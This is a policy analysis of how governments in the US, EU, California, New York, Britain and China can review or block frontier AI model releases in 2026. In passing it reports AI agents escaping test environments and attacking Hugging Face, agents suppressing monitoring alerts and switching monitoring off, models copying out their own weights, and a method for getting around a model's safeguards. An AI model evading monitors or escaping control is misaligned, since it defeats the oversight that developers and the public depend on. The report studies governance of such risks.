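President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, eight weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Much of the order is about defending computer systems, but its third section sets up a way for the government to examine frontier models before release (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026).

The process starts with a classified benchmark, a secret set of tests of a model's cyber abilities. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA had 60 days to develop it and choose a threshold. The NSA's director, after consulting other officials, decides whether a model passes the threshold and so becomes a "covered frontier model". Only cyber abilities count, so a model would not qualify just because it could help someone make a biological weapon or hid its actions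 from monitors.

The rest is voluntary. A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days and work with officials to choose "trusted partners", who get the model early.

Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out that the 30 days end when the trusted partners get access, though they are often described as a review before public release. If a developer planned to give its partners a model on 1 March 2027, the government could have it from 30 January. The order doesn't define a trusted partner, set a date for public release, or limit how long the partners can have the model to themselves.

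An earlier draft of the order gave testers 90 days. According to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), the investor David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, dropped his opposition once the period was cut to 30. The testers may lack resources, since CISA has lost a third of its staff and, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the order relies on existing funds. The order also doesn't specify what happens if the testers haven't finished after 30 days, or if they find a danger that the developer disputes. Because the process is voluntary, the developer could apparently release the model anyway.

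The order's third section ends by stating that nothing in it authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. That statement covers only the third section, and another part of the order preserves agencies' existing legal powers. The Commerce Department has only a consulting role in the new process, but it could still use its export powers against Anthropic ten days later. The order also creates no right to sue, so a developer could not use it in court to prove that its participation was voluntary.

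Trump could not have created a licensing system by executive order alone. Just Security explains that he would have needed either a new law from Congress or an existing statute authorizing it, and the order doesn't cite one.

The government also wants to use the models it reviews. Three days after the order, Trump signed a memorandum directing national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff. The NSA therefore has its own interest in early access.

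### What is known of the August framework

The agencies had until 1 August to turn the order into a working framework, and officials say they met the deadline. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed basic points that were still unclear, including which models it covers and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. It apparently remained unpublished in early December.

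Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* gives the fullest public account of the framework. Companies can submit closed models for the government to review under agreed security terms. The framework explicitly does not restrict open models after release.

The US government has good reason to keep the benchmark secret. A developer that knew the questions could train a model to score just below the threshold, and a foreign government could learn which attacks worry the NSA most. But the US government could still publish the deadlines, the criteria for choosing partners and the procedures for contesting a decision without revealing any test questions.

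Secrecy also helps large companies. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that open-source developers were largely left out of the framework's preview, and that a coalition from the left and right wants the framework published. A start-up can't prepare for a review whose rules it hasn't seen. According to Just Security, the law firm A&O Shearman has advised companies to engage with the agencies early to improve their chances of becoming trusted partners.

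The framework can achieve less because it leaves out open models, which usually end the defenders' head start. Many of the strongest open models are Chinese. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist quoted by Axios, said the framework was never the right tool for those models because it depends on cooperation. The administration has considered other measures, such as putting Chinese developers on the Entity List, a trade blacklist, or making American companies that host Chinese models liable for security breaches. None of these measures would delete copies people have already downloaded.

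### The export-control order against Anthropic

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered the company to stop foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and gave it 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm HSF Kramer. The order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States. The German broadcaster DW reported that it also covered Anthropic's foreign employees.

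Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it responded to an order about foreigners by suspending both models for everyone, including American customers.

The government acted after Amazon researchers reported a way to get around Fable 5's safeguards and make it identify software flaws. Masnick (2026), in *The VCs Who Screamed That Biden Would Kill Powerful AI Models*, notes that Amazon is one of Anthropic's biggest investors, which makes it less likely that the report was an attempt to hurt a competitor. To judge how dangerous the method was, outsiders would still need to know whether it worked reliably and whether other public models could find the same flaws.

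The legal basis was the Commerce Department's power to control exports of sensitive technology. Its Bureau of Industry and Security can use an "is informed" letter to require a single company to get a licence, without writing a general rule. The bureau sent Nvidia such letters in 2025 about chip exports to China. HSF Kramer describes the June order as the first use of export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier models.

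It is unclear whether the law allows this. A Fable 5 user receives only the model's answers, unlike someone who buys a chip or downloads a model's weights and so receives the item itself. A court might have to decide whether using a hosted model counts as receiving an export. The government could argue that detailed instructions for an attack are themselves sensitive technology, but this wouldn't cover most of what people ask Fable to do.

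Anthropic disputed the order but negotiated instead of suing. On 26 June the government let it restore Mythos 5 to a limited set of vetted users. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. Access returned the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

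Legion, a legal technology company whose Canadian staff had lost access, sued. Its case was public by 24 June, six days before the controls ended. The controls lasted eighteen days, which gave a court very little time to act, even though that is a long time for a business to go without a model it relies on.

Cooperating with the government didn't protect Anthropic from the order either. HSF Kramer reports that the company had already given officials a preview of the model and worked with them to reduce the risks.

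### OpenAI's limited preview of GPT-5.6

The government restricted GPT-5.6 before its launch without using any legal power. The White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology policy asked OpenAI to limit the model to approved partners at first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model in advance. A source told Axios that the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability. The administration wanted to be sure OpenAI had adequate safeguards.

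The preview began on 26 June. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI sent the government names of customers and the government gave feedback. OpenAI planned to add more customers the following week.

OpenAI's tests had put the model below the Critical level for cybersecurity. It could find the beginnings of an exploit in the Firefox and Chrome browsers but didn't produce a working one. The limit the government asked for was therefore stricter than OpenAI's framework required. OpenAI agreed to it, but said this kind of process should not become the "long-term default". Altman called the limited preview "bad news" in a public post.

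On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI for a broad launch, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The restriction had lasted about 12 days.

| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Export controls | None; OpenAI agreed to a request |
| Stated reason | A way around Fable's safeguards | Cyber ability similar to that of Mythos |
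| Timing | Three days after release | Before release |
| Procedure | An order with a 90-minute deadline | OpenAI proposed customers and officials gave feedback |
| End | Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June | The administration cleared a broad launch by 8 July |

Neither case used the process in the executive order, because the agencies had not yet finished it. OpenAI presented its preview as a temporary step until they did.

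### Does the White House choose the users?

CNBC reported on 17 July, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the administration was now dictating which companies got access to new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, says that the partner lists for Project Glasswing and Daybreak needed government approval under a programme called Gold Eagle. The White House replied that participation was voluntary.

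Both statements could be true, because a developer may be free to stay out of the programme but unable to choose its own partners once it joins. The word "voluntary" also covers different situations, from a company that asks for help with vetting to one that fears another export order.

The government's role looked narrower by the end of the year. Under Anthropic's published rules, officials helped approve only the top tier of Mythos users. The government may have given up some control after July, CNBC's sources may have been describing its influence over a small number of sensitive customers, or the government may have an informal say outside the published rules.

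### What the existing powers can reach

None of the government's existing powers was designed for approving AI models, and most of them depend on a foreign connection. The last column of the table covers a release open only to US citizens.

| Power | What it covers | Use in 2026 | Could it stop a purely domestic release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Foreign users, including those in the US | The order against Anthropic | Not directly |
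| Emergency economic powers | Dealings in which a foreigner has an interest | No known use against a model release | No |
| Defense Production Act | Priority for government orders; information from industry | No known use against a model release | Probably not |
| Procurement | What the government buys | Dispute with Anthropic over military use | No, though it can cost a company sales |
| Federal Trade Commission | Unfair or deceptive business practices | Investigation of AI companies | Not in advance |

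The emergency powers come from a 1977 law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. A president who declares an emergency over a foreign threat can block transactions with foreign people or companies, for example to cut off customers in a particular country or to stop American firms from paying a Chinese developer. Congress exempted "informational materials", and in 2020 federal judges relied on that exemption when they blocked restrictions on TikTok. An AI company could argue that its model's answers are informational materials too.

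The Defense Production Act of 1950 applies to domestic companies and lets the president put government orders ahead of private ones and gather information from industry. The Biden administration used it to require developers to report safety test results, but Trump cancelled that requirement on the first day of his second term. Reinstating the requirement would give officials more evidence about a model but no power to block its release. The government could try to claim so much of a company's computing power for defence work that little remained for the public, but a court would probably examine whether the defence work was real.

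Procurement gives the government financial leverage over AI companies. In February the Defense Department labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to drop contract limits on domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Brennan Center reports that a federal judge found the label an unconstitutional abuse of executive power, and litigation continued. *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* (Stan, 2026) reports that Michael, a senior Pentagon official, has ruled out Anthropic's return as a supplier. Anthropic could still sell Claude to the public.

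The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act on a domestic release, but generally only after a company has misled or harmed its customers. It can investigate, and in 2021 it made the photo app Everalbum delete algorithms built with deceptively obtained data. A developer that promised to monitor a model and then didn't could face a similar case. A developer that accurately described a model's dangers before releasing it would be harder to accuse of deception.

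Prosecutors usually get involved even later. The June order asks them to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into computers. Such cases punish the user but leave the model available. On 3 December the Justice Department announced guidance on how prosecutors should judge the compliance programmes of companies that build or use AI. STL.News' *DOJ AI Compliance Guidance Targets Corporate Risk* (2026) lists continuous monitoring, independent testing and limits on automated authority among the guidance's priorities. The guidance gives companies a reason to restrict their systems, but it creates no new crime or approval step.

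### A release only to Americans

An export-control order like the one in June would require nothing more of a developer that already runs its model in American data centres, checks every customer's passport, admits only US citizens and gives its foreign employees no access to the model. The developer could continue serving its customers.

The June order shut down the whole service only because Anthropic couldn't tell Americans from foreigners. Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy so that it may collect citizenship data. If other developers do the same, the next order would be less disruptive and less powerful, because developers could keep serving Americans while they negotiated. It also wouldn't stop dangerous requests from Americans.

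Few companies would want to operate this way. Frontier developers employ many foreign researchers, and without them a company may not be able to maintain the model safely. It would also lose every foreign customer. As an illustration, if a model earned $10 billion a year, 40% of it from abroad, an export order would cost the company about $11 million a day in revenue. The government could use the threat of an export order to influence a domestic release that it can't legally forbid.

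In an interview for The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*, Michael promised to use export controls and other executive tools against AI companies that don't cooperate. He helps lead the Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials that Trump set up in October to coordinate AI policy. SBS's *백악관 SIF 공동의장 "정부 비협조 AI 기업 제어할 것"* lists the tools he named, all of which depend on a foreign connection: limits on exporting technology that could help adversaries, full export controls, and bans on use by foreign nationals.

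### The White House accord

The administration's other main approach is to ask companies to police themselves. On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which the White House calls the Accord on Super Intelligence. (Trump has told federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".)

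The companies promised four layers of control, which The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes at length. Each company will monitor its models' abilities and behaviour during training and deployment, and keep them from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways. An internal team will check that these controls work and fix any problems. An outside auditor or evaluator will make its own assessment, and an independent board committee will receive the reports.

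Trump called the accord "morally binding". It creates no legal duties, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, though the accord's text says it may make sense to turn the measures into law "over time". It resembles the voluntary commitments that the Biden administration negotiated with AI companies in 2023.

The four layers govern how a company checks its models, but they don't set a level of danger at which it must withhold a model. The outside auditor, which the company chooses, has no power to stop a release. The company has promised to fix the problem if the auditor reports that a monitor misses most attacks, but not to keep the model offline in the meantime.

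On 3 December the companies agreed on dates, CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports. By 31 December 2026 they are to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce how they will check that models don't enter systems in unexpected ways. They committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim to" have their board committees meet by then.

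These dates could make the accord easier to enforce. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* notes that a public promise could let the FTC punish a company that breaks it. It would be much easier to prove that a company falsely claimed to have hired an auditor than to prove that its controls were not "robust", the word used in the accord. Even then, the FTC would be enforcing only the promise to hire an auditor, and the company could still ignore the auditor's advice.

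The companies also promised to meet regularly to agree on standards, which carries antitrust risk. A joint promise to delay dangerous releases might protect the public, but it could also look like competitors agreeing to restrict supply. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits over companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, who helps lead the Super Intelligence Force, has questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for both safety rules and antitrust exemptions.

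### Is this licensing in all but name?

A licensing system normally has a law that forbids an activity without permission, criteria for granting permission, and a way to appeal a refusal. The federal system for frontier models has none of these in public. The argument that it is still licensing depends on what happens to a company that says no.

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the order against Anthropic served as a warning to every other developer. Two weeks later, OpenAI accepted the government's request and waited for approval before its broad launch. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, also sees an "informal" licensing regime that lacks consistent rules and firm limits on state power. Their shared criticism is harder to dismiss as partisan because they come from different political camps.

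The timing of OpenAI's case weakens the argument a little. Axios' source said OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic lost access to its models. OpenAI therefore had some reason to cooperate apart from the order, such as wanting a say in the new framework. That doesn't explain why it accepted a restriction it openly disliked, which may be because it had just seen what could happen to a competitor.

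The administration defends the framework as voluntary and the interventions as responses to unusually dangerous abilities. Axios' source denied that the government was suddenly becoming more interventionist. Trump told leaders at the APEC summit in November that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry*. Days earlier, his administration had announced new licence requirements for data centres in five countries that supply advanced chips to foreign customers, so his opposition to regulation evidently doesn't rule out export controls.

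The strongest defence of the order is the need for speed. If Amazon's method really gave foreign attackers Mythos's capabilities, waiting 30 days for a review or several months for a court could have been reckless. This is a good argument for an emergency power, but it doesn't justify keeping the criteria secret or giving the company no quick way to challenge the order.

A milder order might also have worked. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) calls for an option between those extremes. Fable 5 could already pass security requests to a weaker model, so the government might have asked Anthropic to do that with every request that resembled Amazon's method and let customers keep using Fable for everything else. This would have addressed the danger more directly than restricting access by nationality, since an American can use the same method.

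Critics disagree about what should replace the current arrangement. The Center for American Progress accepts that a president may need to restrict a dangerous model, and wants Congress to create a temporary power to do so, with public disclosure, court review and a possible congressional override. It worries that secret rules could allow favouritism. For example, an administration could name its own party's national committee a trusted partner before an election and exclude the other party's. The Brennan Center wants Congress to set testing standards and make clear who is in charge.

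Anthropic itself has asked for the government to have a power of this kind. Days after the order, it said that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts" (quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5*, 2026). A large company may find such a process easier to handle than a small one would, but the government could also use the power against Anthropic's own products.

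The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, is more concerned with limiting the government's power. It objects that officials can pull a model from the market without publishing their reasons or meeting any set threshold, and warns that a president could punish a company whose model he considers "too woke". Its conclusion that the company would have no recourse in court is overstated, since Anthropic won a ruling over the supply-chain label and Legion was able to file its case. But a ruling months after an 18-day shutdown gives a company little protection.

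"De facto licensing" fairly describes what happened to GPT-5.6, where officials cleared the first customers and then the public launch, but it is less accurate for frontier models in general. The framework excludes released open models, and no law requires developers to submit closed ones. No developer is known to have released a covered model over the government's objection while staying within the law, which would be a better test of whether the review is voluntary. If the government responded by imposing export controls without new evidence of danger, the review would be mandatory in practice.

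## Which other laws can stop or restrict a release?

China and the European Union have powers over AI releases that the US government lacks. China requires a security assessment before a company opens many generative AI services to the public. In the EU, a developer can launch a model without permission, but the European Commission can tell it to restrict or withdraw the model and fine it for refusing. California and New York rely mainly on disclosure, although California has asked a court to change how OpenAI works. Britain tests models only when developers agree.

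### What the EU requires of the strongest models

According to a European Commission guide, the EU's AI Act applies to companies that place general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever they are based. Its strictest requirements cover models with "systemic risk", meaning their abilities could cause large-scale harm across the EU. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic computer calculations) poses this risk, and the Commission can designate other models as well.

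The provider of such a model must test it, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave, and must assess and reduce its systemic risks. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model from theft and attack. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists the risks providers must address, including biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The American framework covers only cyber abilities. An open licence doesn't exempt a model with systemic risk, according to Arab 48 (2026), so the EU rules also apply to open-weight developers.

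These duties are broad, and the Code of Practice spells them out. Independent experts wrote the code, and the EU published it on 10 July 2025. It is voluntary, but following it is a recognised way for a company to show that it complies with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral have signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

Under that chapter, a developer writes a safety framework and decides what level of risk is acceptable. By the time it launches a model, it gives the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, a report on the model's risks. It promises to proceed only if it judges the risks acceptable, and otherwise to add safeguards, restrict the model or hold it back. It also promises to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, including one in which a model copies its own weights out of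 the company.

The developer judges its own model first, as under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. But the AI Office can read the developer's reasoning, disagree and use legal powers against the company.

### From a request to a recall

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes three powers, each stronger than the last.

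The Commission can begin by asking for documents and any other information it needs to check compliance, though it may talk to the company informally first. A formal request states its purpose and sets a deadline. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the company risks a fine if its answer is incomplete or misleading.

The AI Office can then evaluate the model itself. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 92 Power to Conduct Evaluations* reproduces the two permitted grounds: the company's information was insufficient, or the office wants to investigate a systemic risk. Such an investigation can follow an alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts.

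*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows the European Commission to demand source code, model weights and the servers that run the model for an evaluation, along with every level of access that the provider's employees have. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logs that would record what the evaluators do. Neither OpenAI's agreements with its four outside assessors nor the American framework gives outsiders a comparable right.

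Outside experts can carry out the evaluation, but the Commission has to consider whether they have had a contract with any provider in at least the previous 12 months. Apollo Research and METR would have to disclose their new agreements with OpenAI. The rule protects independence, but few people can test a frontier model, and many of them have worked with providers.

If the European Commission finds a problem, it can ask the provider to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Under *Article 93*, it can ask for risk reduction only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk. The text doesn't repeat that condition for a restriction or recall, which only has to be "necessary and appropriate". A developer would probably still contest a recall that wasn't based on an evaluation.

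The Act calls these measures requests, but a provider that refuses one can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Anthropic's annualised revenue was $65 billion in August, and 3% of that would be about $1.95 billion.

Before it imposes a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The company can see the documents the findings are based on. The Commission must impose the fine within five years of the conduct, according to the text of the *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) published by the Future of Life Institute.

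### Can the Commission stop a launch in advance?

Those steps could easily take longer than a developer needs to launch a model. Suppose a developer with weak monitoring announces that in ten days it will release a model able to break into power grids. The Commission could request documents, but the model would probably be public before the Commission finished evaluating it.

Under the July regulation, the Commission can act faster when there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest. It can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, even before it opens formal proceedings. It needs only a *prima facie* finding that the company has broken the Act, meaning that the evidence looks sufficient at first sight.

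This emergency power is the closest thing in EU law to a power to block a frontier release, but it has two weaknesses. First, the Commission has to identify a likely breach as well as a danger, and a developer could argue that it can't breach its duties as a provider before it places the model on the market. Second, the power appears in a regulation that the Commission adopted to set out procedures, but the Act's own list of measures doesn't mention interim orders. A court might therefore have to decide whether the Commission was entitled to give itself this power.

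An order would also cover only the EU market. The company could launch everywhere else, and people in other countries could still use the model to attack Europeans.

### How the Commission has used its powers

Before August, the Commission depended on the companies' goodwill. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that OpenAI offered it access to GPT-5.5-Cyber in the spring, but that four or five meetings with Anthropic had produced no access to Mythos Preview. Only 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, Agence Europe reported. Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2* reports that the office added 38 people in the summer.

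The Commission sent its first formal requests on 29 August. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, says in TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* that about ten companies with the most advanced models received questions about safety, and about twenty others received questions about copyright and training data. She confirmed that the recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies. The safety questions covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

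The requests to OpenAI and Anthropic concern the attack on Hugging Face and the break-ins by Anthropic's models at three organisations. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these documents insufficient. On 9 October the Scientific Panel held a special meeting about models that had escaped control.

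The Commission has not announced any finding against either company or any restriction on a model. It is building its own secure test environments, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Until those work, it may struggle to use all the access it can legally demand.

### Models that stay inside the company

The AI Act was written mainly for products on the market. It exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on sale, and its recitals exclude some purely internal uses. The Commission therefore has a much weaker claim to authority over a model used internally than over a public chatbot.

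The two incidents have led to a legal dispute over this gap. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reports that a Commission official told Euronews, "We won't enforce in the testing phase." The official added that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face, which has EU customers. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, disagrees. He says the Act clearly doesn't cover testing, and that it is "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escaped agent as one a company has put into service.

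Scannell's reading fits the Act's wording better. The exemption doesn't protect tests "in real world conditions", but the Act defines those as tests of a system for its intended purpose, and OpenAI did not intend its agents to break into Hugging Face. The Commission's argument from the Act's aims is stronger, because loss of control is one of the risks that providers must address, and a model can escape before anyone sells it.

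Under its reading, the Commission still couldn't restrict most internal use. It could act after a model escaped and harmed people in the EU, but it couldn't stop a company from running a dangerous model inside a poorly isolated network. It can ask companies that already sell models in the EU how they test their next ones, and the answers may show that a company's safeguards are poor in general.

### Disclosure and auditing in California and New York

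A state can make a developer publish information, have someone audit the developer, or forbid a release. California and New York have passed laws that make developers publish information, and California has begun work on audits, but neither state's frontier AI law lets officials block a release.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10^26 operations. These developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and a report on each new frontier model when they release it. State law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage in a single event, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic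 releases*. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state.

SB 53 covers more of what happens inside a company than the AI Act does. Large developers must address catastrophic risks from internal use in their frameworks and regularly send the state a summary of their assessments of those risks. Officials can therefore learn about a dangerous model before its release, but they can't order the company to stop using it.

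The law also lets the attorney general sue a developer that breaks its own published framework, for example by releasing a kind of model the framework forbids. But developers can weaken this constraint by making vaguer promises. The maximum penalty is also small, at $1 million per violation, which Anthropic earned about every eight minutes at its August revenue.

AB 1405 and SB 813 together provide for a register of AI auditors and standards that auditors must meet, and Governor Gavin Newsom has brought forward their introduction. Compulsory tests by independent auditors and a state power to order an emergency shutdown remain recommendations from Newsom's expert panel.

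A register helps buyers and regulators find qualified auditors, but it doesn't solve the problem of who pays them. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies so that the companies keep working with them.

New York's legislature came closer to a prohibition in 2025, when it passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have barred large developers from deploying a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed this ban and made the law similar to SB 53. The final version, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires developers to publish a framework and report safety incidents within 72 hours. It also creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. Penalties go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million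 for later ones.

The deleted sentence would have let the state argue in court that a model's risk was unreasonable, although developers could still have released models without prior approval. Under the final law, a company that accurately describes a serious danger, follows its framework and releases the model anyway has probably complied.

### California's suit against OpenAI

California is using laws that predate frontier AI to seek a court order that SB 53 doesn't provide for. On 16 November 2026 Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the Hugging Face attack. He wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

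The suit makes two main claims. Bonta argues that OpenAI created a public nuisance, which is conduct that endangers the community at large, by testing models it knew to be dangerous in an environment they could escape. He also argues that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unfair and fraudulent business practices, by assuring the public that its tests were strictly controlled.

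According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, Bonta's office says OpenAI has admitted the 80 or more losses of control cited in the suit. In the complaint, the state also accuses OpenAI of answering its subpoenas with little more than blog posts, public information and redacted messages. OpenAI replies that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards, and that California is singling it out for a problem every major developer has found. No court has tested the allegations.

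A court could limit deployment by injunction, even without a licensing law. For example, a judge might forbid OpenAI to run models with reduced refusals until an outside expert had confirmed that the models couldn't reach the internet. OpenAI needs to test models this way to decide whether they have crossed one of its thresholds, so the order could delay a release as well as the tests. The order would also apply to OpenAI's internal use of the models, where the AI Act is weakest.

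OpenAI can argue that an order is unnecessary because it has already changed the practices that led to the attack. Bonta's best answer is to cite the more recent problem OpenAI reported in October, that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring. Even if he proves that the danger continues, a judge has no staff to test models and would have to rely on rival experts to write technical limits. An order could also take years, unless Bonta persuades the judge to grant a preliminary one before trial.

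California also has power over OpenAI through a binding safety agreement, which Attorney General Rob Bonta obtained in return for accepting the company's 2025 restructuring. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), citing Politico, says the agreement requires an internal committee to review each model's safety and security. The committee can halt a release. The state can't make that decision itself, but it can enforce the agreement if OpenAI ignores the committee or takes away its role.

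### What liability can and can't do

Damages can make a careless release too expensive, though unlike an injunction they don't forbid it. Florida's suit against OpenAI over ChatGPT, filed in June, includes claims of negligence and strict liability, under which a company can owe damages even if it took care. The state is also seeking an injunction and penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land (2026).

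Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $10 billion in damage, and the developer expects courts to make it pay half, for an expected liability of $50 million. A month of further testing that halved the risk would save the developer $25 million in expected damages. It should therefore wait if the delay would lose it $10 million in sales. If the delay would lose it $270 million, roughly what a month of withholding Mythos Preview cost Anthropic in the earlier illustration, a developer that cared only about money would launch now.

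Liability is weakest as a deterrent for the worst harms. No developer could pay for a disaster that killed thousands of people, so developers have less reason to worry about damage beyond their assets. Victims also need to show which model the attacker used, which is difficult if the attacker ran a downloaded copy. Lawsuits are a better deterrent for smaller, more frequent harms, where the victim and the product are obvious.

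Older laws can also restrict one function of a model that is already public. In January 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta told xAI to stop the creation of non-consensual sexual images and child sexual abuse material, after users made such images with its model Grok. His letter relied on existing civil and criminal law (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI*, 2026). That month, the European Commission also opened an investigation of Grok's images under the Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms. These laws work best when the output itself is illegal, and they give officials less basis to act when a model can find software flaws that nobody has yet used in an attack.

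### Britain

Britain has no statute on frontier AI. AISI tests models before release because developers agree to it. It can't demand a model, postpone a launch or fine a company that refuses.

AISI has nevertheless had better access to models than regulators with stronger laws. In the spring, AISI was testing Mythos Preview directly while the Commission was still holding meetings about it. Developers may find it easier to share a model with a body that can't punish them, and AISI has specialists who can give them useful results.

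Cooperation with AISI produces evidence about a model but doesn't determine whether it is released. AISI found that GPT-6 Astra sometimes carried out supply-chain attacks in simulation, and OpenAI released the model. British regulators can enforce existing laws on data protection, online safety and consumer rights, but none has a general power to keep a frontier model off the market on the basis of its capabilities.

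### China

China comes closest to an approval system for public releases. Under its interim measures on generative AI, which took effect in August 2023, a company must complete a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities if its public service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. Officials interpret this condition broadly enough to cover general chatbots. In practice, companies wait for the filing to be accepted before they launch.

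For the assessment, companies test the model's answers under a technical standard. They prepare at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks, and at least 90% of a sample of answers must be acceptable. They also show that the model refuses the questions it should and doesn't refuse too many harmless ones. If a service breaks the rules later, officials can order corrections or suspend it. They can also block foreign services.

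The system was designed mainly to control content. The 31 risks it covers include political subversion, discrimination and breaches of privacy, so a model that is very good at finding software flaws could still pass. The measures also exempt research and internal use that doesn't serve the public in China. They regulate services, so a company that only publishes weights for others to download may not be covered. Z.ai's two-week delay and DeepSeek's new policy both concerned weights, and both were the companies' own decisions.

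### Powers before and after release

| Law or system | Before release | After release | Evidence needed | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Urgent order to keep a model off the market; its reach over unreleased models is disputed | Information requests, evaluation, restriction, withdrawal or recall | For an urgent order, an apparent breach and a risk of serious damage | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
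| California, SB 53 | Published framework and summaries of internal risks; no power to block | Incident reports within 15 days | Breach of the law or of the developer's own framework | Up to $1 million per violation |
| California, AB 1405 and SB 813 | Register and standards for auditors; no power to block | The same | Not applicable to a release decision | None that stops a release |
| New York, RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Published framework; no power to block | Incident reports within 72 hours | Breach of the law | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
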